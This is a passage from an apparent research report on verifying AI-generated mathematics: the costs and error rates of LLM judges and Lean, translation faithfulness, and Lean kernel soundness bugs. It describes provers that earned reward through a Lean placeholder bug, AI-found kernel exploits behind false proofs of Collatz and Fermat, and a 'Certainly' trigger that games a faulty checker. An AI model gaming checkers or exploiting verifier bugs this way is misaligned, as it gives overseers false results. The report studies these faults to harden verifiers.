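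*SemantEq* (Li, Ammanamanchi and colleagues, 2026) demonstrated the problem with 104 pairs of statements that the researchers considered not equivalent. GPT-5.6 Sol proved that each statement implies the other for 43 of the pairs with one prompt and 45 with another. The researchers then added a program that checks the finished proof. It allows only certain steps, such as rearranging the logic or rewriting with an equation from Mathlib, and requires the proof to make real use of the assumed statement.

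The program accepted none of the 104 pairs. With the best prompt, it accepted 330 of 407 equivalent pairs, rejecting about 19% of the faithful translations. The perfect record on the 104 pairs is less impressive because of how they were selected. The original labels had marked all 104 as equivalent, and the researchers reconsidered 88 of them because their own methods had failed to accept those pairs in both directions.

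In a separate test on 100 non-equivalent pairs, a version of the method without a language model accepted none, while an older method, BEq+, accepted 54. Li and colleagues picked or built many of these pairs to expose this kind of failure, so 54% is not a typical error rate. All such methods also depend on the trusted version being correct, since a translation that repeats its mistakes will pass.

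Mohammad and Sheikh's test needs no trusted version. A language model proposes statements that should or should not follow from the original theorem, and Lean tests whether they follow from the translation. For example, one translation left out the word "closed" from the theorem that a function continuous on a closed interval is uniformly continuous there. The function 1/x exposed the omission because it is continuous on the open interval (0, 1) but not uniformly continuous there.

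On a test set whose errors were mostly artificial, the method caught 89.6% of unfaithful translations and wrongly flagged 3% of faithful ones. An LLM judge with the same false-positive rate caught 63.3%. If 19% of translations were unfaithful and the method's error rates stayed the same, about 2.5% of the translations it passed would be unfaithful. It did worst on errors in the type of number or object, which Lean's arithmetic conventions make easy to overlook, catching only 66% of them.

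Asking a language model to review the translation is simpler but can produce many false alarms. Ammanamanchi and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 a problem, its Lean version and a description of one type of error, and asked whether the translation contained that error. Over 92 problems and six types of error, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, with a precision of 0.24, or about three false alarms for every real error it found. Some of the false alarms may have pointed to a real error of a different type. However, the problems came from sources with known errors, so precision could be lower on a cleaner benchmark.

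Zhang and colleagues got better results by having two models grade the whole translation and accepting it only if both gave at least 9 out of 10. On a random sample of problems that Aristotle had translated, human reviewers agreed with 44 of the judges' 46 acceptances. But only six of the 53 translations that compiled were unfaithful, and the judges accepted two of them.

As with proofs, a judge's rejections become less reliable as the work it grades improves. This may explain why so few of GPT-5.2's rejections of the newest models' work were correct. GPT-5.2 was also inconsistent, and in one case gave essentially identical translations scores of 10 and 2.

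Another approach is to show the translation to the person who wrote the original. LeanSide turns its Lean statements back into ordinary language, so students who didn't know Lean could see how it had interpreted their work. When Guo and colleagues asked the students whether each interpretation matched what they had meant, the students agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps. But the researchers had prompted them to check, and students working alone might not.

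Research papers are harder to check in this way. In a discussion Rute (2025) started, *Standards for Lean proofs of unsolved problems*, the mathematician Timothy Chow argues that an ordinary referee would find it very hard to confirm that a Lean theorem matches the one in a paper, even with a cooperative author. Chow suggests starting with well-known open problems. For these, Rute proposes that the Lean community publish formal statements in advance, so that everyone who claims a proof has to prove the same thing. Rute acknowledges that these statements could contain mistakes too, but people would have a chance to find them before anyone claimed a proof.

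## When the proof-checking software itself is wrong

A false proof can pass even when the formal statement matches the original problem. The program that reports success may miss a gap in the proof. The proof may rely on an extra axiom, or on compiled code that gives a wrong answer. The kernel may also have a bug that makes it accept an invalid step.

Bugs in compiled code or in the kernel are especially serious because they can let someone prove a contradiction, and therefore any statement. Lean would then accept even the false claim about primes, with no limit on n. A policy that found such a bug could use it on every problem.

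### When the success message is wrong

Lean's editor shows double check marks beside a theorem once the kernel has accepted its proof. The Lean Language Reference warns that the marks appear even if the proof depends on another theorem that is unfinished. Programs that test provers commonly compile each proof and also search its text for "sorry", the placeholder for a missing part.

Before version 4.20, a bug in Lean could let an unfinished proof pass both of these checks. A tactic that looks for a known theorem to finish the proof sometimes left a placeholder without triggering the usual warning, and the word "sorry" never appeared in the text. According to Ammanamanchi and colleagues, at least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 had this fault. One was for a MiniF2F problem. The other two were by the 7-billion-parameter version, for problems from PutnamBench, a collection of Putnam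 problems written in formal languages. DeepSeek had described the fault in its technical report.

Three proofs would barely change a benchmark score, but the fault can be much more common. In *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, Vamshi and Yang (2026) ran the 7-billion-parameter model on 659 PutnamBench problems with Lean 4.15, which still had the bug. They compared separate attempts at each problem with a tree search that used Lean's verdicts to choose which proof plans to pursue. They then listed the axioms that each passing proof relied on, which exposes any leftover placeholder, however it got past Lean's check.

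| Prover and method | Attempts per problem | Solved before the audit | Solved after the audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek, separate attempts | 32 | 13 | 9 |
| DeepSeek, separate attempts | 128 | 18 | 10 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 32 | 27 | 16 |
| DeepSeek, tree search | 128 | 44 | 25 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, tree search | 32 | 26 | 26 |
| Goedel-Prover-V2, tree search | 128 | 36 | 36 |

The audit removed between 31% and 44% of DeepSeek's solutions. Without it, DeepSeek's tree search would have appeared to beat Goedel's at both budgets. Quadrupling the number of separate attempts would have appeared to solve five more problems, when it solved one more.

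The tree search also counted each accepted proof as a reward, so a false proof could make its branch look promising. Auditing proofs after the search corrects the score, but auditing each one before rewarding it would also stop the search from pursuing the exploit. Vamshi and Yang don't attribute the higher number of false proofs to the search, and they ran each PutnamBench setting only once.

Provers trained with reinforcement learning will not necessarily exploit every loophole that raises their reward, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues conclude that they will. Goedel-Prover-V2 and Kimina-Prover used the same version of Lean as DeepSeek's prover, but the audit found no proofs from either that used the exploit, on any of four benchmarks. A model has to come across an exploit before training can reinforce it, as the arithmetic experiments with the word "python" showed. DeepSeek's exploit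 used an ordinary tactic, so the model could easily have found it by accident.

An audit can have the same kind of fault as the program it audits. *Proof-Carrying Evolution* (2026), which uses Lean to check theorems about control systems, describes an early audit that read a proof's axioms from the text printed while the proof compiled. Submitted code can alter that text, and the audit accepted a proof of a contradiction. AI agents assigned to attack the system found the problem. The researchers replaced the audit with a separate program that gets the dependencies directly from Lean, and added a test with a fake axiom that the program must reject.

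### Trusting compiled code

The kernel can do calculations itself, but slowly, so Lean lets a proof run compiled code and use the result as an axiom. The kernel doesn't repeat the calculation, so the proof is valid only if the compiler and the compiled functions are correct.

Some Lean functions have two versions, a logical definition that proofs refer to and a faster compiled version that the computer runs. If the two give different results, someone can prove a contradiction. *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes such a case, which the security company Trail of Bits found while using GPT-5.6 to review code. The function extracts part of a string. For certain extreme inputs, the logical definition gave an empty string while the compiled version returned the whole original. Trail of Bits used the contradiction to "prove" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines,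 and Lean's editor showed its check marks.

Lean's developers merged a fix for the underlying memory error about three hours after the report and removed the remaining mismatch within five days. The kernel had worked correctly throughout. Anyone who listed the proof's axioms would have seen a fourth besides the standard three.

A developer can avoid this kind of error by rejecting every proof that relies on compiled code, but some of those proofs will be correct. The Lean Language Reference describes certain built-in tactics that use compiled code as generally trustworthy. External checkers can't confirm these tactics' results because they don't have Lean's compiler. For a training reward, rejecting some correct proofs is probably acceptable, since a model could use one mismatch to earn the reward on every problem.

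### The false disproof of the Collatz conjecture

On July 25, 2026, Ramana Kumar published a Lean "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, written with AI help. The conjecture, which is nearly a century old, is that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even and multiply it by 3 and add 1 when it is odd. Starting from 6, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1.

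Kumar's file contained no "sorry", and Lean's kernel accepted it. So did a slightly outdated copy of nanoda, an independent kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, explains in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that the proof exploited two unrelated bugs.

Lean's bug involved nested data types, such as a tree that stores its branches in a list. The kernel converts these into a simpler form before checking them. If the container type had a parameter that its contents never used, the parameter disappeared in the conversion. The kernel never checked it, so a proof could hide an invalid expression in that parameter.

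nanoda did check that expression. But the older version failed to check a type name in one kind of expression, and the proof used an expression of that kind. Bailey's program had received a fix for this about a week before anyone reported the Lean bug, so an up-to-date copy should have rejected the proof. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence but can't rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. Joachim Breitner, one of Lean's developers, suggests that models had recently become good enough to find such bugs.

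Kiran Gopinathan reduced the disproof to a short proof of a contradiction and reported it on July 28. The developers posted a fix an hour later. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) acknowledges that Comparator, the program that checks a submitted proof against a trusted statement, would not have caught the problem. At the time, Comparator used only the official kernel.

Lean's normal input checks would have caught the invalid expression, but Lean also lets users write programs that send definitions straight to the kernel. Some people suggested restricting those programs, but De Moura calls this misguided because an attacker could still alter the stored proof files or the computer's memory. The kernel has to reject invalid definitions wherever they come from.

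### More kernel bugs

The Collatz bug was one of several that people found with AI that summer. A few days earlier, Patrick Hulin had found another with GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running malicious code in the same process as the kernel (Lean Language Reference, *Lean 4.32.1*, 2026), so it did not affect comparator. After the Collatz case, Daniel Selsam at OpenAI used a cybersecurity AI to look for more kernel bugs. De Moura reports that nanoda caught every bug that this search found.

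A soundness bug lets a proof checker accept a false theorem. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) identifies five in the August release, including two the developers had patched in July. Only two of the five, the Collatz bug and one of those Selsam found, could make comparator accept a false proof.

In September, Lean's developers fixed three more soundness bugs that AI testing had found, according to the Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026). *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* (2026) reports that an OpenAI agent had used one of them to construct two different proofs of a contradiction.

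A bug reported by Selsam shows how a harmless-looking shortcut can make a kernel unsound. The kernel often has to check whether two expressions are equal by definition. Its test sometimes misses equal expressions, which normally leads only to the rejection of a valid proof. To save time, the kernel grouped expressions it had found equal. It might then treat A and C as equal because each had matched B, even though a direct comparison of A and C would have failed. Its answers therefore depended on the order of earlier comparisons, and someone could exploit this with a carefully built input to prove a contradiction. The kernel now stores only the pairs it has directly compared.

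Independent kernels can share a bug. The Lean Language Reference reports that nanoda also accepted a false proof based on one of the later bugs. The developers believe that lean4lean, another kernel, was unaffected. In the Collatz case, lean4lean had the same bug as the official kernel because Mario Carneiro had copied the official kernel's handling of these data types. Nanoda did not have that bug. Checking proofs with both nanoda and lean4lean would probably have caught both bugs, provided that nanoda was up to date.

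Other proof assistants have similar problems. A researcher using Claude found seven kernel bugs in Rocq, an older system formerly called Coq.

### Comparator and the independent kernels

Comparator protects against most of the faults described so far. It requires the theorem and every definition the theorem depends on to match the trusted file exactly. It also rejects unapproved axioms, so it should have caught the unfinished DeepSeek proofs, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues list that bug among those Comparator does not address.

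*FrontierMath Erdős* adds another precaution by running the AI model and comparator in separate containers without network access. The benchmark's developers still have to trust the kernel, comparator and the software that isolates the submission.

Checking a proof with more than one kernel reduces the risk that a kernel bug lets a wrong proof pass. After the Collatz case, comparator's public website began running nanoda by default. Lean's developers also added the exploit to the Lean Kernel Arena, a public collection of tests for kernels. A kernel that passes these tests rejects the known exploits they cover, but it may still have undiscovered bugs.

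By October 2026, Lean had a single command for checking a project with several kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). Its strictest mode runs the official kernel, nanoda, lean4lean and two new kernels. It also runs a version of the official kernel that stops if it detects memory corruption, which could otherwise produce a wrong verdict without warning.

One of the new kernels, con-leche, comes with a proof that it can't accept a contradiction. Claude wrote both the kernel and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that set theory contains a model, meaning a mathematical structure, in which every theorem con-leche accepts holds. No structure can satisfy a contradiction, so con-leche can't accept one if set theory is consistent. This rules out programming mistakes like the one behind the Collatz disproof. The extra assurance doesn't make con-leche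 slower, since it needs about 31% fewer instructions than the official kernel to check Mathlib.

The official kernel checked con-leche's proof, so a kernel bug could have let a mistake through. That seems unlikely, because the proof would have had to trigger the bug without Breitner noticing. Possible bugs in Lean's compiler, which turns con-leche into the program that runs, are a more practical concern. The Trail of Bits example shows what can happen when compiled code differs from its logical definition.

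To reduce this risk, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust and proved that the translation, called con-ron, follows the same checking procedure. A false proof would then have to get past two programs built with different compilers. De Moura thinks the two compilers are very unlikely to have the same bug.

Some uncertainty would remain even with perfect software. A theory like Lean's can't prove its own consistency, so any consistency proof has to assume something further, as con-leche's does. *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁* points out that consistency is enough to guarantee that some proved theorems are true, but not others. It is enough for the claim about primes. If that claim is false, some n gives a number that isn't prime, and Lean can confirm this by calculation. If Lean also proved the general claim, it would be inconsistent.

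A disproof of the Collatz conjecture, by contrast, might show only that some number never reaches 1, without naming it. If that is false, every number reaches 1, but no finite calculation can check them all, so the false theorem need not lead to a contradiction. To trust such a theorem, we need to know that Lean's theory proves only true statements, which is a stronger condition than consistency.

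### Several kernels or a smaller one

Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, thinks Lean's kernel does too much. In *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026), written two days after the Collatz fix, he compares an independent checker to a spare car towed behind the main one. When the main car breaks down, the spare doesn't work either. Paulson knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught a false proof that the main kernel accepted.

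De Moura's postmortem, published two days later, partly answers Paulson's point. nanoda caught all the bugs that OpenAI found, and its current version would probably have rejected the Collatz proof. But OpenAI was deliberately looking for bugs. None of these cases involved a false theorem that people believed until another kernel rejected it, which would answer Paulson more directly.

Paulson's main argument is that Lean's kernel design is riskier than Isabelle's. Lean's kernel contains rules for complicated data types, and a mistake in any of them can make the whole system unsound. Isabelle and related systems start from a few basic rules and construct such types outside the kernel. Paulson admits that this is tedious, but a mistake in one of these constructions can't introduce a contradiction. The Collatz bug supports the argument, since it was in a kernel rule for such a data type. Paulson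 acknowledges that Isabelle has had soundness bugs too, and recommends the simpler systems HOL Light and HOL4 to anyone whose main concern is soundness. Paulson considers the safest option to be Candle, a version of HOL Light whose implementation has been proved correct.

The systems also differ in what they store. Lean saves a complete proof object, which another program can check later. Paulson considers this an unnecessary burden on memory, because a programming language can guarantee that only the kernel creates theorems. De Moura considers saved proofs a major advantage, because the kernel can check them in a separate process from the code that produced them. This separation matters more when the proof may come from an AI model that exploits loopholes.

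The two approaches are compatible, and Lean's developers are pursuing both. Arthur Adjedj is revising the official kernel and working on simpler ones. The case for several kernels looks stronger than Paulson allowed in July, but the bugs also suggest that a simpler kernel would have fewer undetected errors.

*The Industrialization of Noise* (2026) is much more pessimistic. It attributes nanoda's failure in the Collatz case to blind spots shared by both kernels, and argues that AI now produces so many proofs that most flaws will go unnoticed. De Moura's account contradicts the first claim, although the later bug that fooled both kernels fits it better. The second claim doesn't account for computers' ability to recheck proofs without anyone reading them. But de Moura says the current way of running external kernels won't scale to the libraries of more than a billion lines that some people now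 propose.

In September 2026, a security specialist and a Lean programmer bet $256 on whether a false AI-generated Lean proof would survive serious scrutiny within a year. To count, the proof must pass comparator and attract attention from at least two experienced Lean programmers, who must take at least 48 hours to find the flaw. The stake is small, so the bet is weak evidence of how confident either person is.

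The security specialist and the Lean programmer both expect AI to find more soundness bugs. The specialist is betting that a false proof will survive review, because training rewards models for passing the checker and models often learn to cheat. A person or model that learned to fool the kernel might also learn to fool the reviewers. The programmer thinks that exploits are fragile and look suspicious when people examine them with different tools. For example, the invalid definition in the Collatz proof produces an error when written as ordinary Lean code. The programmer is more worried about a small exploit hidden in a very large proof.

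A misleading formal statement would also settle the bet, and adding kernels would not prevent this. In *The Limits of Machine-Certified Mathematics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Karazoupis describes submitting a deliberately misleading version of the Goldbach conjecture to comparator's public website, where all six kernel checks accepted the proof.

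## What each verifier costs and covers, and what combining them gains

No verifier is cheap, strict and general at once, so developers have to weigh price and which subjects a verifier covers along with its error rates. Many combine two verifiers.

The judge prices in the table below come from *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (Grayzel, 2026) and are based on calls paid for at May 2026 rates. The Lean figure comes from *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) and covers translating a problem and its answer, searching for a proof and checking it. The price for repairing tests comes from Rajan's audit of coding tasks, as reported by Gupta and Joshi.

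| Verifier | What it checks | Usual error | Can a policy exploit its errors? | Cost per item | Mathematics it handles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final-answer checker | The last number or expression | Rejects right answers in an unexpected form | Rarely with a wrong answer, but guesses and memorized answers can earn full reward | Almost nothing | Questions with one short answer |
| Executable tests | Selected cases | Accept work that fails on other cases | Yes, if one trick works on many tasks | Computing time, plus about $0.40 to repair a weak set of tests | Programs, constructions and numerical claims |
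| LLM judge | The whole written argument | Accepts wrong proofs | Yes, through wording, layout and hidden gaps | $0.0016 to $0.16 | Any field, but less reliably in specialist ones |
| Rubric with an LLM judge | A list of required steps | Gives credit for missing or invalid steps | Yes, by appearing to cover each step | At least one judge call, plus writing the rubric | Problems with a known solution |
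| Lean | A formal proof of a formal statement | Rejects correct work that is incomplete in code or too slow to check | Yes, if the statement is faulty, and occasionally through a software bug | About 1.6 seconds, including translation and proof search | Fields whose definitions the library contains |

### What a verdict costs

Grayzel gave five models 200 olympiad proofs, each with a reference solution, and compared their pass-or-fail decisions with those of human graders.

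| Judge | Agreement with humans | Price per proof |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 87.5% | $0.0016 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 86.0% | $0.0035 |
| Majority of the three cheap models | 85.5% | $0.0087 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 85.5% | $0.162 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, default setting | 84.0% | $0.035 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 79.5% | $0.0036 |

A grader that failed every proof would have agreed with the humans 71.5% of the time. The differences among the top five are too small to rank them, and GPT-OSS-120B averaged only 85.1% over four runs. But grading the 80,000 solutions in the hypothetical training run described at the start would cost about $130 with GPT-OSS-120B and $13,000 with Opus 4.7.

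The small models' accuracy probably depends heavily on having a reference solution. When Naik and colleagues tested judges without one, the small open models were less accurate than the frontier models and up to 25% less consistent. The 12-call method described earlier closed much of that gap. At Grayzel's price for GPT-OSS-120B, it would cost about 2 cents a proof, which is less than one call to Gemini. The frontier models also ranked proofs slightly better in Grayzel's test, which matters if a training run bases rewards on scores instead of passes.

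Grayzel then ran the three cheap models on all 1,000 proofs in the benchmark. When all three had to approve a proof, precision was 0.855 and recall 0.777, so about one in seven accepted proofs was wrong. Requiring only a majority lowered precision to 0.744 and raised recall to 0.912.

Those precisions depend on the share of correct proofs in the benchmark, which was about a third. The published figures imply that the unanimous rule accepted about 7% of wrong proofs and the majority rule about 16%. If a tenth of a policy's proofs were correct and these rates held, 44% of the proofs accepted unanimously would be wrong, and 62% of those accepted by majority. The majority rule has the higher J, 0.75 against 0.71, so a policy would learn faster from it if the errors were random. The unanimous rule is probably safer against a policy that learns to exploit the verifier's errors, but Grayzel did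 not train one.

Experts' time limits how many solutions they can grade. The 2025 olympiad test required two readings of each solution. If each reading took 15 minutes (an illustrative assumption), reading 80,000 solutions twice would take 40,000 hours, or about 20 years of full-time work for one person.

Checking a finished Lean proof is much quicker. At the 15-second limit that Kim and Yun set, 80,000 proofs would need at most 333 hours of checking, which a developer can spread over many machines. Producing the formal proof takes longer. Chen, Fu and colleagues' training run took about 100 seconds per step when it used an answer key. Translating and proving one answer for each of 128 problems added about 200 seconds per step, while a 72-billion-parameter LLM judge added 80. These times are from the start of training. The system stores its verdicts, so the extra time shrinks as answers recur.

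More proof attempts confirm more correct answers, but with diminishing returns. On MATH-500, up to 16 attempts per problem confirmed 87.6% of the correct answers in 324 seconds. Raising the limit to 64 confirmed 91.1% in 656 seconds.

Formalizing research proofs takes far more work, as it did for Fermat's Last Theorem and the three-dimensional Poincaré conjecture. Most papers take less work than either, but even a short paper can take a lot if Lean lacks the definitions it uses.

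### Where Lean's library runs out

A translator can use only objects that Mathlib defines or that the translator defines itself. *FaithSieve* (Wang, Wu et al., 2026) therefore describes the library as the practical limit of what Lean can check. The paper says geometry and combinatorics are difficult. A geometry problem may depend on a diagram and a sequence of constructions, and a counting problem often needs its own encoding of the things to be counted. It also says that definition-heavy university mathematics needs more work.

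Coverage varies widely between problem sets. The translator used by Chen, Fu and colleagues produced a valid Lean statement for 97.1% of MiniF2F problems, 74.2% of Putnam problems, 71.5% of the undergraduate problems in ProofNet and 66.7% of problems from the 2025 AIME. These rates depend on the translator's skill as well as the library's contents.

Results by field are just as hard to interpret. In one test, FaithSieve, which uses Lean to help a language model find the first error in a proof, gave the right verdict and location for all 40 linear algebra proofs, 97.5% of the abstract algebra proofs and 60% of the convex analysis proofs. The same model without Lean also did worst in convex analysis, at 50%, so the proofs themselves may have been harder to judge.

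### Asking a model only when a rule rejects

Rule-based answer checkers seldom accept a wrong answer, so a model can review only the answers they reject. *TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows why this helps. Early in training, the rule-based checker found no correct attempt on about 50% of problems, compared with 35% for LLM graders. GRPO therefore got no learning signal from about 15% of the problems, even though the policy had sometimes solved them. By the end of training, the checker had rejected at least one correct answer on 46.7% of the training problems.

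Gupta and Joshi report that their small verifier, TinyV, raised scores by 2.6 to 2.8 points and added 6% to the time for each training step. Huang and colleagues' version of the design, described earlier, gained 2.3 points and added 25.7% to training time. Their reviewing model writes out its reasoning before each verdict, which may explain part of the extra time.

The main weakness of this combination is the reviewing model's false positives, because the model can overturn correct rejections but not wrong acceptances. If the errors of the two MATH-500 verifiers from the start of the report were independent, combining them would reduce the share of correct answers rejected from 10.4% for the rule alone to 1.7%. But the combination would accept 33.6% of wrong answers, the same as the LLM alone, and J would fall from 0.90 to 0.65. The LLM would have to accept fewer than about 9% of wrong answers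 for the combination to improve on the rule alone.

Huang and colleagues' combination did much better than this on a fixed set of answers, with precision above 98%. But such precision may not hold once a policy starts training against the verifier, as their fine-tuned judge showed. Gupta and Joshi note that TinyV's false positive rate is unreported.

Another way to limit a model's influence is to use it only when every attempt in a group fails. Gupta and Joshi report that this avoided the reward hacking that occurred when a process reward model supplied the whole reward. But every attempt in those groups is wrong, including any that the model scores above the rest.

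### A Lean check on the most common answer

Chen, Fu and colleagues use Lean instead of an answer key. The policy answers each problem eight times, and the system takes the most common answer. One model translates the problem and that answer into Lean, a second checks the translation, and a third looks for a proof. If it finds a proof, every attempt with that answer earns a reward of 1.

When the search fails, the answer may be wrong or the proof may be too hard to find. The system then uses a fallback reward that slightly penalizes the most common answer. It ranks the other attempts by how many of them agree.

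Suppose four attempts at the question about primes answer 41, three answer 40 and one answers 39. Lean can't prove that 41 is the smallest n, since 40 gives a non-prime value. With the experiments' settings, the fallback gives −0.0025 to each attempt that answered 41, +0.086 to each that answered 40 and −0.25 to the one that answered 39. Training then favours 40, the right answer. But if four attempts had answered 40, three had answered 41 and the prover had failed to find a proof, the same rule would have favoured 41.

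The table gives average scores on nine benchmarks, five of them mathematical.

| Reward during training | Qwen3-1.7B | Llama-3.2-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| True answers | 35.56 | 31.53 | 43.90 |
| Lean check with the fallback | 35.40 | 31.85 | 43.90 |
| Lean check, with no reward if the proof fails | 33.48 | 30.63 | 43.23 |
| LLM judge | 33.98 | 30.88 | 41.61 |
| Most common answer, unchecked | 32.64 | 30.92 | 41.42 |

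The Lean check scored almost as well as true answers on one model and as well or slightly better on the other two. But another result suggests that separate runs can differ by more than most of the gaps in the table. One variant rewarded the most common answer whether or not Lean proved it. As described, this is the same reward as in the last row, yet Qwen2.5-7B scored 34.16 with it, compared with 41.42 in the last row. Chen, Fu and colleagues attribute the low score to rewarding the majority answer after a failed proof, but the last row's method does that too. Training on unchecked majority answers is prone to collapse, so the other methods may vary less between runs.

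Translation remains the weakest step. A translation that compiles with the wrong meaning can let a wrong answer pass, and the model that checks translations had a precision of only 80% to 88% on three test sets. Chen, Fu and colleagues describe translation failures as harmless because they lead only to the fallback, which is true of translations that won't compile. On the training problems, 84.5% of the answers the Lean system accepted were right, compared with 75.9% for an LLM judge.

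Lean also proves only the answer, not the reasoning in each attempt.

### Lean as evidence about single steps

FaithSieve examines the reasoning itself by splitting a proof into small steps and recording what each one assumes and what remains to be proved. A language model rates how suspicious each step looks. FaithSieve then concentrates its Lean checks on the earliest suspicious step and up to six steps before it, because checking every step would take too much compute.

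For each selected step, the system writes out the claim that has to hold. In the false proof about primes, that claim would be that n² + n + 41 is prime whenever no prime below 41 divides it. A computer algebra program checks purely numerical claims, and the system translates the rest into Lean. It then gives each translation a faithfulness score

S = √(P × C) × H

Here P measures how well the translation preserves the assumptions, C how well it preserves the conclusion, and H whether the whole statement keeps its meaning. If the score is too low, the system revises the translation. Otherwise, it tries to prove the claim if the step looks sound, or to refute it if the step looks wrong. For the claim about primes, n = 40 is a counterexample. The language model uses this evidence to identify the first wrong step or accept the proof.

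Wang and colleagues compared FaithSieve with a single direct verdict from the same model, GPT-5.4.

| Result | Olympiad, direct | Olympiad, FaithSieve | University, direct | University, FaithSieve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right verdict and first error | 72.3% | 81.4% | 75.0% | 84.5% |
| Wrong proofs accepted | 8 of 197 | 8 of 197 | 4 of 70 | 6 of 70 |
| Correct proofs rejected | 33 of 153 | 14 of 153 | 22 of 130 | 9 of 130 |

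FaithSieve rejected far fewer correct proofs and was better at locating errors, but it accepted no fewer wrong proofs. That makes it more useful for giving feedback than for preventing reward hacking. The low acceptance rates for wrong proofs may be hard to reproduce with newer provers, because GPT-4o, an older model, wrote all the proofs in this test.

The improvement requires many more tokens. In a test on 50 problems, FaithSieve used about 125,000 tokens per problem, 137 times as many as a direct verdict. Asking GPT-5.4 more often didn't have the same effect, as five direct verdicts on the university proofs reached only 76.0%. In another test, on arithmetic and logic puzzles, Qwen3.5-9B scored 61.0% with FaithSieve, compared with 51.0% from taking the most common of 241 direct verdicts, which used about the same number of tokens.

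The faithfulness check is the least reliable step. Human experts reviewed 135 translations and judged 20 unfaithful, and the check had passed 13 of those. It is still useful, because when Wang and colleagues loosened it, accuracy on the olympiad proofs fell to 70.9%, slightly below that of the direct verdict.

### A trusted grader every few steps

A developer may be able to use a trusted grader for only part of a training run. Egashira and colleagues tested this in their arithmetic experiments by replacing the faulty checker with the exact one at regular intervals. For faults that had stalled progress, using the exact checker every tenth step was mostly enough to keep the model improving, though more slowly than when it was used at every step. For a fault that had caused collapse, the same schedule only slowed the decline, and preventing the collapse required the exact checker every second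 step.

In most cases, the models kept producing the trigger word, "Certainly", anyway. The faulty checker rewards every answer that contains it, and the exact checker rewards correct answers with or without it, so a correct answer containing the word earns full reward from both.

Once every attempt contains the trigger, the faulty checker gives them all the same reward, so the model learns only on the steps that use the exact checker and improves slowly instead of stalling. Collapse is harder to prevent, because when nine steps use the faulty checker for every one that uses the exact checker, the bad behaviour that comes with the trigger can spread faster than the exact checker can correct it.

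A policy trained this way may solve more problems, but the faulty checker still can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The same could happen with proofs. A trusted grader shouldn't mark down a correct proof for having step headings, so a policy could keep using them to get higher scores from a weaker judge.

How a developer uses the trusted verdicts matters too. Moya and colleagues used trusted verdicts to correct every update in the digit experiment instead of saving them for separate steps. Gupta and Joshi describe another study in which a policy learned mainly from its own majority answers. Obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers chose the problems deliberately, but not when they chose them at random.

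Exact verdicts cost almost nothing for arithmetic, but not for proofs. Each of Egashira and colleagues' runs had 500 steps with 256 attempts per step, so checking every tenth step took 12,800 exact verdicts. Opus 4.7 could grade that many proofs for about $2,100. But in Grayzel's test it agreed with human graders no more often than the cheaper GPT-OSS-120B, so its higher price is not a reason to trust it more. Human experts would need 3,200 hours at 15 minutes per proof.
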